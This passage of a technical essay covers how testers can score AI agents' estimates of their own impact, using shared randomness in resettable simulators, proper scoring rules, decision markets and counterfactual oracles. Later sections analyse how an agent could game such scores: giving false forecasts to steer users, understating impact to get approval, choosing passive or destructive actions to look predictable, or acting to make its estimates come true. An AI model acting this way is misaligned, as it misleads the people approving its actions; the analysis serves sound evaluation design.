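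In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use another assumption, noise monotonicity, for the same purpose. For one failed run of a sepsis simulator, they estimate an 82% chance that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overruled an AI assistant at step 10. They acknowledge that other models consistent with the same probabilities can give different effects.

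### Real luck and programming conventions

Testers who wrote the environment can look up f and record u, so they can determine the single-run effect inside the simulator. Whether that effect is informative about the real world depends on what u represents.

The variable u fairly represents chance in the world if it records things that are the same whatever the agent does, such as when other people's emails arrive or whether a supplier has run out of stock. Buesing and colleagues use a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes around a grid that it can barely see. The only unknown is the layout. Once that is fixed, every push has a definite result, so "what if the agent had pushed the other box first?" has a definite answer. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, give arrivals, obstacles and the actions of other agents as examples of noise that an observer can recover from what happened.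 They contrast these with a gamble that nobody played, since nothing in the observed run shows how it would have come out.

The noise is a programming convention if the code only compares a random number with a probability, as simulators A and B do. Nothing in a real colleague corresponds to u = 0.3. One can check for this by rewriting the code so that high numbers mean success where low ones did before, while keeping every probability the same. If the single-run answer changes, and there is no reason to think either version is more realistic, the answer came from the code.

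In that case it is better to ask the agent for the average effect. "The reminder raises the chance of getting the report today from 40% to 60%" is true in both simulators. The testers could also replace the random number with causes, such as the colleague's calendar and workload. The single-run effect would then have a meaning, but the testers would need evidence of how workload affects the colleague's response.

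Most environments contain both kinds of noise. Testers can fix the events that would have happened anyway and average over the rest. Buesing and colleagues prove that a similar method, which infers some of the noise from an observed run and resamples the rest, introduces no bias if the model is right.

Estimates of what would have happened can be much more accurate when they reuse the chance events of the original run. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) had a language-model agent configure a mobile network and asked how the network would have performed under a different instruction. For the correct answer, they reran a detailed network emulator with the same random seed. Their method inferred the noise from the original run and fed it into a simpler simulator. Its average error was 0.15 for data speeds and 0.35 for delays, compared with 0.28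 and 0.52 for a fresh run of the detailed emulator with new noise.

An estimate the agent makes before acting can't depend on luck that hasn't happened yet, so the agent can at most state the probabilities. It can make a claim about a single run only afterwards, when the run has revealed some of the noise.

### How the branches drift apart

Giving both branches the same random seed often isn't enough to share the randomness. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and most simulators hand out the next number to whatever asks for one. Suppose the sequence begins 0.31, 0.85, 0.12, and the reminder adds one question that the no-action branch never asks:

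| Number | Its use without the reminder | Its use with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Does the server fail? | Does the colleague open the reminder? |
| 0.85 | Does a customer complain? | Does the server fail? |
| 0.12 | Does the printer jam? | Does a customer complain? |

If the server fails whenever its number is below 0.4, it fails without the reminder and survives with it. Comparing the branches then makes it look as if an email about a report saved the server. From this point on, the two branches' random numbers no longer line up, so sharing a seed is no better than using different ones.

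Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, describe the same fault in epidemic simulations, where a purely beneficial measure could appear to cause deaths. To fix this, they give each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers, determined only by the overall seed, the decision's name and the time step. Each simulated person has a fixed place in that sequence, so an extra decision in one branch doesn't change the numbers other people receive.

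People born in only one of the branches complicate this, because if people are numbered in order of birth, an extra birth shifts the number of everyone born later. Klein and colleagues therefore derive a baby's place in the numbering from a parent's random draw. An office simulator has the same problem with new emails and invoices. If it looks up an email's random number by a running count, one extra message changes the random number for every later one, so it should look the number up by something like the sender and subject instead.

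Aligning the random numbers removes only the spurious differences between runs. If the reminder leads the colleague to spend the afternoon on the report and miss a customer's call, the missed call is a real effect of the reminder, and its consequences can grow. An action can therefore help in some runs and do harm in others, even when the runs share the same randomness. In a simulation of an HIV prevention programme by Klein and colleagues, a few pairs of aligned runs had more infections with the programme than without it, because real chains of events led to the extra infections.

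### How many runs it takes

Sharing randomness never changes the average effect, but it can change how many runs the testers need to measure it. The variance of the difference between two outcomes is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, each of the first two terms is 0.24. The covariance is zero for independent runs, which leaves 0.48. For a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05, the number of runs per branch is

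n = 1.96² × 0.48 / 0.05² ≈ 738.

In simulator A with shared randomness, the difference equals 1 for 20% of pairs and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.16 and n falls to 246. In simulator B, the difference is always 1 or −1, and the variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

| How the testers draw the noise | Variance of the difference | Pairs of runs for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, simulator A | 0.16 | 246 |
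| Separate draws | 0.48 | 738 |
| Shared, simulator B | 0.96 | 1,476 |

Sharing randomness cuts the number of runs needed by two-thirds in A and doubles it in B. In general the variance is b + c − (b − c)², so the number of runs needed depends on how outcomes pair up across the two branches, which independent reruns can't show. The testers can find out whether sharing randomness helps by running a few dozen pairs with it and checking whether the outcomes in the two branches tend to match.

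A test of 1,000 actions with 738 runs per branch would take nearly 1.5 million runs, or 492,000 with the savings in A. Few testers could afford either number if the runs involve a large language model. With 30 pairs of runs for each action, the interval is about ±0.25 for separate draws and ±0.14 for shared draws in A. Both intervals are too wide for a tester to tell whether an agent that estimated an effect of 0.1 was more accurate than one that estimated 0.3.

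Aligned numbers reduce the runs needed most for small effects and short horizons, when the two branches still share most of their history. Klein and colleagues simulated a treatment for bleeding after childbirth. Measuring its effect on mothers' deaths to a given precision took 38 times fewer runs with aligned numbers when 10% of mothers received the treatment, but only 3 times fewer when 90% did. In the HIV simulation, aligned numbers reduced the runs needed to count infections averted 24-fold after 5 years, 2.3-fold after 20 and 1.4-fold after 50. An agent's impact after an hour should likewise take far fewer runs to measure than its impact after a month.

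*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to comparing language models. Two identical models can answer the same question differently because their random draws differ, so a tester may need many answers to establish that the models are equally good. If the models share draws, they give the same answers. On three standard benchmarks, sharing draws cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

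They also found that when a judge picks the better of two answers, the share of comparisons a model wins can depend on whether the answers used the same draws, even with unlimited data. With more than two models, the ranking can change too. The share of runs in which an action helped can likewise depend on how the runs were paired, so testers who report it should describe the pairing. They don't need to do this for the average effect.

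### Separating the action's effect from luck

Kim and colleagues have a learning agent use shared randomness to work out which of its actions helped. An ordinary world model is a learned simulator that takes a state and an action and simulates what comes next using new random draws. Their counterfactual world model also takes in what actually happened, and predicts how that outcome would have differed if the agent had taken another action and the random draws had stayed the same. They compare this to editing a picture instead of generating a new one.

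They build such models in two ways. With a simulator, they generate pairs of outcomes that share noise and train the model to predict one from the other. Without a simulator, they train an ordinary world model based on diffusion, a method that turns random noise into an image in small steps. They run the steps backwards from the observed outcome to recover its noise, then forwards with a different action.

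To separate luck from the action's effect, they write the total reward as G(ε, u), where ε is the randomness in the agent's choice of actions and u is the environment's noise. Luck is V(u), the average reward over the agent's possible choices when the environment's noise is u. Its standard deviation is σ_luck. What remains, G − V, is how much better or worse a choice did than the average choice under the same noise. The quantity σ_inter measures how much this advantage varies with the noise. With m branches for each decision, they prove that sharing the noise gives a less variable learning signal than independent branches whenever

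σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) · σ_inter.

So sharing helps when luck affects every action alike, and may not when luck determines which action is best. Simulator B is an extreme case of the second kind. If the agent sends the reminder half the time, V(u) is 0.5 for every u, so σ_luck is zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulator A, σ_luck is 0.45 and σ_inter is 0.20, a ratio of 2.2. The condition requires 3.4 when there are two branches, but sharing still saves two-thirds of the runs.

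Kim and colleagues tested the method on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The obstacles appear at random whatever the dinosaur does, so they are real luck in the sense above. When the researchers asked what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped, the ordinary world model tended to change the obstacles too. Its error in drawing them was 9.57, compared with 2.34 for the counterfactual model.

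Agents that learned from four branches with shared noise hit 3.3% of obstacles on average, while those that learned from independent branches hit 7.3%. When learned models supplied the alternative branches, the averages were 3.8% and 7.9%. The averages come from 15 training runs, and the results for independent branches varied so much (±14 percentage points, against ±0.4 with shared noise) that a few failed runs probably account for much of the gap. Sharing noise seems to have helped more by making training reliable than by improving the typical agent.

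The agents in *Look Back* never state an estimate of their impact. The counterfactual model also works only once the outcome is known, so it could help an agent explain what its action changed, but not predict this before acting.

### Sharing randomness inside a language model

If the agent replans after the branches separate, its own random choices are part of the noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applies Gumbel-max to each token the model produces. In its example, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Changing "blue" to "purple" and continuing with new random draws may produce something unrelated. With the original draws, the model says that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first answer.

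Reusing the seed can fail here too, because the edited input can have a different number of tokens, which shifts the draws. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random-number generator at every token. They also warn that counterfactual stability may no longer hold when a model samples only from its most likely tokens, as many do. When the draws weren't saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer draws that are consistent with the finished text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise on a changed prompt to produce alternative versions of students' writing, with a setting for how strongly the noise keeps the new text close to the old.

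Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar decision. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead, with option 2 now being to face the animal. Reusing the token-level noise makes "2" more likely again, so an agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to face the lion just because of how the options are numbered.

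Their remedy is to describe the action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous", and to favour options with the same meaning in the new situation. The method needs only samples of the model's output, so it also works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. In tests on a text-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved meaning better than the token-level method. But a person or another language model has to choose the categories, and an agent that hid from the bear might count as cautious, injured or bad at fighting, each of which implies a different response to the lion.

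For an agent that replans, the token-level noise is therefore mostly a convention, like the number that determines whether the colleague replies. Testers can keep events outside the agent, such as incoming mail and server failures, the same across runs, while drawing the agent's choices afresh in each run and averaging over them. Kim and colleagues divide the noise the same way and prove that their learning method stays unbiased when the counterfactuals are exact.

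## How to score an impact estimate, and what the score rewards

Once the testers have measured how the branches differ, they need a formula to compare the agent's estimate with that difference. The formula depends on whether the estimate is a list, a probability or a number. Some common formulas reward an agent for stating something other than what it believes. Even a good formula can change an agent's behaviour if the agent also chooses the actions whose effects it estimates.

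### Lists of changed items

Suppose the agent has to list the files that will be missing at 13:00 because of its action. It names all 15 files it is about to delete, although only 9 of them will differ between the branches.

- Precision is the share of the listed files that really differ: 9/15 = 0.6.
- Recall is the share of the real differences that the agent listed: 9/9 = 1.0.
- F1 is twice the number of correct entries divided by the combined length of the two lists: 2 × 9/(15 + 9) = 0.75.

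An agent can get perfect recall by listing all 100 files, or perfect precision by listing one file it is sure about. Those answers have F1 scores of only 0.17 and 0.20.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues count an entry as correct only if the model gets both the changed field and its new value right. They add up the entries for all questions before calculating the score:

F1 = 2 Σ Hⱼ / (Σ Pⱼ + Σ Rⱼ),

where Pⱼ is the number of changes the model predicted for question j, Rⱼ is the number of real changes, and Hⱼ is the number of correct predictions. Long lists dominate a pooled score like this. Suppose one action changes 1,000 fields and 99 others change one field each. An agent that gets the first action entirely right and names a wrong field for each of the others scores 0.91, but its average F1 per action is 0.01. It seems sensible to report both.

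Under their rules, a question isn't scored if nothing changed and the model predicted no change, so a model can't earn points by predicting no change where little happens. In an impact test, however, "no difference" can be the hardest answer to get right. An agent that deletes only the 6 temporary files has no impact at 13:00, but it gets no credit for correctly leaving its list empty. Testers should therefore also report how often the agent recognises that an action makes no difference.

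F1 also encourages guessing. Over a long test, listing an extra item that has probability p of differing adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the score rises whenever p is more than half the F1 the agent would otherwise get. An agent that would otherwise score 0.4 gains by listing anything with more than a 20% chance of differing, and a reader can't tell these guesses from the entries the agent is sure about.

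### Probabilities

To tell which items are guesses, testers can ask for a probability for each item, such as "There is a 95% chance that deleting this file will make a difference at 13:00." Let f be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the item differs and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (f − y)². The logarithmic score is −log f if the item differs and −log(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both.

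Both are strictly proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines these as rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Many natural-looking formulas are not strictly proper. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016) gives the example of scoring by |f − y|, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, when an event has a true probability of 0.4. A forecaster who says 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.48, while one who says 0 has an expected loss of only 0.40. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.24 for the honest forecast and 0.40 for the forecast of 0.

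Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier score into two parts:

E[(f − y)²] = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

where p is the true probability. The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is chance, which no forecaster can remove.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat confident mistakes very differently. If an agent gives a 1% chance to something that then happens, it gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. If it had said 0.01%, the Brier score would hardly change, but the logarithmic score would double to 9.2. If it had said 0%, the logarithmic score would be infinite. The logarithmic score suits cases where wrongly dismissing a risk could lead to a permanent loss. But one such 0% estimate would make the average over 1,000 actions infinite, so testers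 who use this score should set a minimum probability that the agent may state.

### Quantities

For the number of files, or any other quantity, the usual choice is squared error. Let D = Y(1) − Y(0) be the difference in one pair of runs, τ its average over many pairs (the average effect), and q the agent's estimate. Since q − D = (q − τ) − (D − τ), squaring and averaging gives

E[(q − D)²] = (q − τ)² − 2(q − τ) E[D − τ] + E[(D − τ)²].

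The middle term is zero because D is τ on average. The last term is the variance of D, so

E[(q − (Y(1) − Y(0)))²] = (q − average effect)² + Var(Y(1) − Y(0)).

The agent controls only the first term on the right, and makes it zero by reporting the average effect. How the testers pair the branches changes the second term but not the best answer. In the example of the reminder, the average effect is 0.2:

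| How the testers draw the noise | Expected squared error if the agent says 0.2 | If it says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, simulator A | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Separate draws | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Shared, simulator B | 0.96 | 1.05 |

The correct answer is better by 0.09 in every row. But a perfect agent in simulator B scores much worse than a poor one in simulator A, so testers shouldn't compare raw scores from different environments.

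Absolute error, |q − D|, lacks this property because the best answer is the median of D. The median is 0 in the first two rows and 1 in simulator B, so an agent would do best to say that the reminder has no effect in the first two rows and always works in simulator B.

Testers can also remove the noise from the score. If they run n pairs, with average difference D̄ and sample variance s², then

(q − D̄)² − s²/n

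equals (q − τ)² on average. Boeken and colleagues prove the equivalent result for yes-or-no outcomes and the Brier score. Two runs per action are enough, although a single result can then be far off or even negative, so only the average over many actions means much.

An agent may also want to say how unsure it is about a quantity. Suppose it isn't certain that the noon job is switched on, and gives even odds that its impact will be 9 or 15 missing files. The continuous ranked probability score works for such forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives it as

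CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, y is the result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 when x has reached the result and 0 before that. If the measured impact is 9, the agent's forecast is off by 0.5 all the way from 9 to 15, so the score is 6 × 0.5² = 1.5. An agent that had confidently said 15 would score 6, and one that had said 9 would score 0.

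This score is also strictly proper, but a forecast of the whole distribution of single-run effects is only as meaningful as the way the branches are paired. The first forecast below is correct for simulator A and the second for simulator B.

| Forecast of the single-run effect | Expected CRPS in simulator A | In simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Helps in 20%, no effect in 80% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Helps in 60%, hurts in 40% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

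If the pairing is only a programming convention, an agent that understands the colleague perfectly can still get the worst score in the table. In that case, asking for one distribution per branch is better, because the pairing doesn't affect those distributions.

### One forecast for each branch

Asking the agent to forecast each branch also shows how it arrived at its impact estimate. If its forecasts are off by e₁ in the action branch and e₀ in the no-action branch, its impact estimate is off by e₁ − e₀, so equal errors cancel, but if the errors are in opposite directions, their sizes add.

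| What the agent gets wrong | Forecast with action | Forecast without | Implied impact | Error in impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 90 | −9 | 0 |
| Thinks the folder started with 120 files | 101 | 110 | −9 | 0 |
| Doesn't know about the noon job | 85 | 100 | −15 | −6 |
| Is off by 2 in opposite directions | 79 | 92 | −13 | −4 |

Whether the second agent deserves full marks depends on why its errors cancel. A miscounted folder adds 20 to the forecasts for both branches whatever the agent deletes, so its next impact estimate may well be right too. If the two errors had unrelated causes and just happened to be the same size, the next estimate would probably be wrong. One pair of forecasts can't distinguish these cases, but a few dozen pairs can, because errors with a common cause will keep matching.

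Answering some questions requires the levels as well as the difference. If the owner wants to know what share of the folder the deletion will remove, the second agent will answer 9/110, or 8%, but the correct answer is 10%.

It makes sense to also ask the agent for its impact directly, instead of only calculating it from the two forecasts. If it forecasts 81 and 90 files, a difference of 9, but claims an impact of 15, it evidently accounted for the noon job in the forecasts but not in the impact estimate.

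### What a simple predictor would score

An F1 of 0.75 sounds respectable until one notices that an agent can get it by listing its own deletions. Testers should therefore score some simple predictors on the same cases:

| Predictor | Missing files it reports | F1 | Error in the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My action makes no difference" | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Everything that has changed since the start | 19 | 0.64 | 10 |
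| The agent's list of its own deletions | 15 | 0.75 | 6 |

The middle predictor uses the result of the action branch, which the agent doesn't have when it makes its estimate. It shows what a person would score by mistaking the before-and-after change for impact. The two measures also rank the first two predictors differently, because including the right 9 files among its 19 raises the middle one's F1 but doesn't reduce its error in the number.

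In an environment where nothing changes unless the agent acts, a predictor that just lists the agent's own actions can score 1.0. If 900 of 1,000 test cases are like this and the other 100 are like the folder, this predictor averages 0.975, so an agent could get the same score without being able to predict what would have happened without it. Testers can report scores separately for the cases in which the simple predictors fail. They can also calculate a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's loss to the predictor's loss. A skill of zero means that the agent did no better than the predictor. An agent that estimates 10 missing files has a squared error of 1, against 36 for the list of deletions, so its skill is 0.97.

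Chen, Zhang and colleagues include a static predictor, which always predicts no change. They also run a predictor that reads the answers from the simulator and should score exactly 1. Any other score means the scoring program has a mistake.

When chance affects the outcome, testers may need many runs to show that even a perfect estimate beats a simple predictor. For the reminder, the correct answer of 0.2 has an expected squared error only 0.04 lower than "no effect". To distinguish a gap of that size from noise at the usual 95% level, testers need about 185 pairs of runs with separate draws, or about 62 with shared draws in simulator A.

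### When the agent chooses what it has to forecast

Even an honest, perfectly informed forecaster has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an outcome with even odds and 0 for a certain one. Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can reduce this loss, because its actions determine which outcomes it has to forecast. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that all strictly proper scoring rules give better expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme, so a forecaster with any influence over events has a reason to make them more predictable.

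For an impact estimate, the unavoidable loss is the variance of the difference between the branches. If the branches share their randomness, an agent can reduce this loss to zero by doing nothing and estimating zero impact. It can also do so by deleting all 100 files and correctly estimating that 90 fewer will be left at 13:00. Both score better than a useful reminder with an uncertain result, so the score can make an agent passive or destructive.

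Economists have studied a related problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed as a way of choosing between actions. Experts forecast the outcome of each action, and the decision maker picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Only the forecasts for that action can earn or lose anything, because nobody finds out what the other actions would have led to.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how this rewards dishonesty, and Boeken and colleagues adapt their example to the Brier score. To apply it to the overdue report, suppose a phone call would work 50% of the time and an email 25%, and the user will choose whichever the agent rates higher. If the agent is honest, the user makes the call and the agent's expected loss is 0.25. If the agent claims that a call works only 20% of the time, the user sends the email and the agent's expected loss falls to 0.19. The user gets a worse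 result, and nobody discovers the false forecast because the user never makes the call.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays experts for improving on its current forecast, so this expert can earn money only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore does best to claim that B's chance is below 70%.

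They prove that such a market rewards honesty strictly only if every action has some chance of being the one taken. The market divides each score by the probability of the action, so the expected payment for a forecast is the same whatever the manager is likely to do. If the manager hires A with probability 0.01, scores for forecasts about A are multiplied by 100. But the manager must sometimes hire the worse developer, and the smaller that risk, the larger the payment the market might owe. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the random choice by rewarding forecasts of observable stand-ins for the consequences, which separates the experts' scores from the decision.

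In a resettable environment, the testers can run every action, so they don't need to choose one at random. They make the call in one branch, send the email in another, and score both forecasts. The agent said 0.2 for the call when the truth was 0.5, which now worsens its score by 0.09 on average, and it gains nothing by steering the user towards the email.

This works only for the actions that the testers run. If the agent draws up the list of options, it can leave out the unpredictable ones. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that most work on decision markets assumes the experts don't care which action the decision maker takes. An agent that earns a reward for finishing the clean-up has a stake in the decision and may understate its impact to get the deletion approved. A proper scoring rule then helps only if the loss from a false estimate outweighs the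 gain from approval.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also affect its own outcome, without anyone choosing between actions, because people react to it. Suppose the colleague who owes the report sees the agent's forecast that it will arrive today, and is discouraged by a low number. If the agent says f, the true probability becomes

p(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f.

A forecast of 0.4 is the only one that is correct once the colleague has seen it, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the agent forecasts 0, the true probability falls to 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20. The agent gets a better score for a false forecast that also makes the report less likely to arrive.

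*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best expected score. It also shows that under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulated random situations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities it led to was 0.100.

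For two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, provided there is a limit on how strongly outcomes react to forecasts. The rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so it is impractical for training or paying anyone. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with two outcomes and occasional audits.

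Impact estimates partly avoid this problem because they are conditional. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and distancing always prevents the cases. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. Similarly, an agent's estimate of "nine fewer files if I delete these than if I don't" stays true if the owner reads it and refuses permission. It could become false if the owner approves the deletion but then moves some files elsewhere.

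If the testers store an estimate outside the environment, simulated colleagues can't react to it, but the agent still remembers it. An agent that keeps working after the branches separate can therefore make its estimate come true. For example, if it estimated that 9 files would be missing, it might notice at 12:30 that the number will be 12 and restore 3 of them. An idle agent can't do this. If the agent replans, the testers can prevent this by copying it at the snapshot, asking one copy for the estimate, and running the branches with another copy that never saw the question.

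### Counterfactual oracles

An oracle, in AI safety research, is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed one that has no reason to influence the people who read its answers. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody then sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. Otherwise people read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. The reward is

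R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the quantity in question and S is a proper scoring rule. Since only unread answers earn anything, the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it.

In the experiment, a small neural network (the "oracle") predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. During training, the oracle's error falls to zero for unread predictions but not for those that people read.

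A reset test works much like an erasure event because nobody in the environment sees the estimate, but the testers can score every estimate instead of a small random share. As with erasure, a good score shows only that the estimate was right in a world where nobody reacted to it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle design in which the erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning.

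Two of Armstrong and O'Rourke's warnings also apply to impact tests. The first is that the automatic scorer has to be safe from manipulation, so the agent shouldn't be able to reach the program that compares the branches. The second is that if an erasure hides one oracle's answer, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because people would react to the second answer and the first oracle would have to account for that. Similarly, if the testers want to know what happens when nobody sees an estimate, no other agent in the environment should publish one.

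### Reducing the incentive

The testers ask for the agent's estimate after receiving its request, so its answer can't change which action it has to forecast. It therefore can't gain by misrepresenting one option to steer the choice towards another. But an agent that expects the question can choose a predictable action beforehand. The testers can keep the question secret the first time, but an agent trained over thousands of episodes will learn to expect it.

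Asking at random is a partial remedy. If the testers ask about 1 in 20 actions and give a bonus for accuracy, an agent that switches from an action with even odds to one with a certain outcome gains an average of 0.25/20 = 0.0125 per action instead of 0.25. This helps only if the agent also has a reward for its task that outweighs the bonus. If the testers rank agents by their average score per question, asking less often doesn't reduce the gain from switching.

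Testers can pick the actions themselves, for example from requests that other agents made. The agent then has no influence over which actions it is scored on, and every agent faces the same questions. But this doesn't show how well an agent predicts the effects of actions it would choose itself, which is what the person approving them needs to know. An agent may know more about its own actions because it has just inspected the files, or it may be overconfident because it has already decided to go ahead.

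Another option is to let the agent choose its actions but remove the reward for predictability by subtracting the estimated variance, as described above. An honest, well-informed agent then has an expected loss of zero for both the phone call and the email. However, the correction doesn't remove the loss that comes from the agent's ignorance. Suppose the agent thinks the success rate of an unfamiliar action is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Its best forecast is 0.5, which will be off by 0.3 either way, so its expected loss is still 0.09. The agent would still do better by sticking to familiar actions.

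Boeken and colleagues also prove that accuracy can safely be part of the reward if it counts for less than the task. The reward is the value of the outcome plus a proper score multiplied by a weight, which must be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two actions. With a weight of 0.2, and 1 minus the Brier loss as the score, an agent that is honest about the phone call gets 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one that makes the false claim gets 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. If two actions have almost equal value, though, the weight has to be close to zero. The method also assumes that the testers can put a number on what the user wants.

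If the developers keep the score out of training, the agent never learns to pursue it, but they lose a way to improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, for example, uses a Brier reward to train agents to forecast their own success. Hudson notes that the incentive could still come from a model that searches for high-scoring answers by itself, or from selection among models, such as a company releasing whichever version scored best. A middle course is to train only on estimates that nobody read. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that this protection can work even for a plain sequence predictor with no reward function.

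The last remedy is to have a separate model make the forecast. That model doesn't control the action, and the acting agent isn't scored on the forecast. But if someone uses the forecast to choose an action, the forecaster can raise its score by steering them towards a predictable one, like the expert in a decision market. Hudson's solution is to score two or more forecasters against each other, rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision then raises all the forecasters' scores equally, so none of them gains by it.

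In Hudson's simulations, with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate across all the actions. The decision maker's results also stopped improving earlier. Competing forecasters avoided both problems. Hudson deliberately let the training take account of how each forecast affected the decision, so the simulations show what the incentive can do, not how often it arises in ordinary training. The theory also assumes all the forecasters have the same information.

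A relative score doesn't show how good the forecasts are, because two equally ignorant forecasters both get zero. The testers still need an absolute score for their report. A separate forecaster also has to guess what the agent will do next, which matters if the agent replans, and the testers can't tell from that forecaster's accuracy whether the agent understands its own impact.

Testers can use the reset to check whether any of this affects a particular agent. They run it many times from the same snapshot, telling it in half of the runs that they will score its impact estimates, and compare its actions. If the agent sends the reminder in 70% of the runs without the announcement and 40% of the runs with it, the scoring has changed its behaviour, and testers can learn little from its accuracy in the announced runs about the actions it would normally take.

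## How causal inference checks estimates against known effects

Economists and advertisers can rarely reset the situations they study, so they check their methods against effects known from another source. This is usually a randomised trial, which gives a reliable estimate of the average effect. Some researchers have instead simulated the outcomes, and a few have run real computer systems under every condition they wanted to compare.

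### A job-training programme

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. The organisers randomly assigned about half of the 6,600 people in the main evaluation to a control group that got no training. Robert LaLonde (1986) used this trial to test the methods economists relied on when they had no trial. He kept the trained people, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, and applied standard adjustments for differences such as age, education and earlier earnings. He then compared the resulting estimates with the trial's.

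*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) re-examines LaLonde's results. With the trial's own control group, every method estimated that training raised yearly earnings by around $851 for women and $886 for men. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, implying that training had reduced earnings. The groups differed greatly before the programme, when men in the trial earned about $3,000 a year and men in the surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the accurate ones.

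Imbens and Xu then try newer methods on a subset of the men whose earlier earnings are better documented. The trial's estimate for this subset is $1,794. Subtracting the average earnings in one of the surveys from the trained men's average gives −$8,497. The newer methods, many of which give more weight to survey members who resemble the trained men, all give positive estimates, and several come close to $1,794.

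The survey-based estimates are much worse for particular kinds of men than they are on average. Based on the trial, the estimated effect ranges from −$236 to $3,817, depending on a man's characteristics. With the survey as the control group, it ranges from −$5,667 to $7,102. The average looked accurate because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The two sets of estimates agree better once Imbens and Xu drop the men who have no close counterpart in the survey.

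They also run a placebo test by estimating the training's effect on 1975 earnings, which has to be zero because the training started in 1976. With the trial's control group, the estimate is close to zero, but with the survey groups every method finds a large loss. This suggests that the main estimate's close match with $1,794 was partly luck, though it doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, because the placebo test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment. Without the trial, nobody could have known that the estimate was close, and the placebo test would have been a reason to doubt it.

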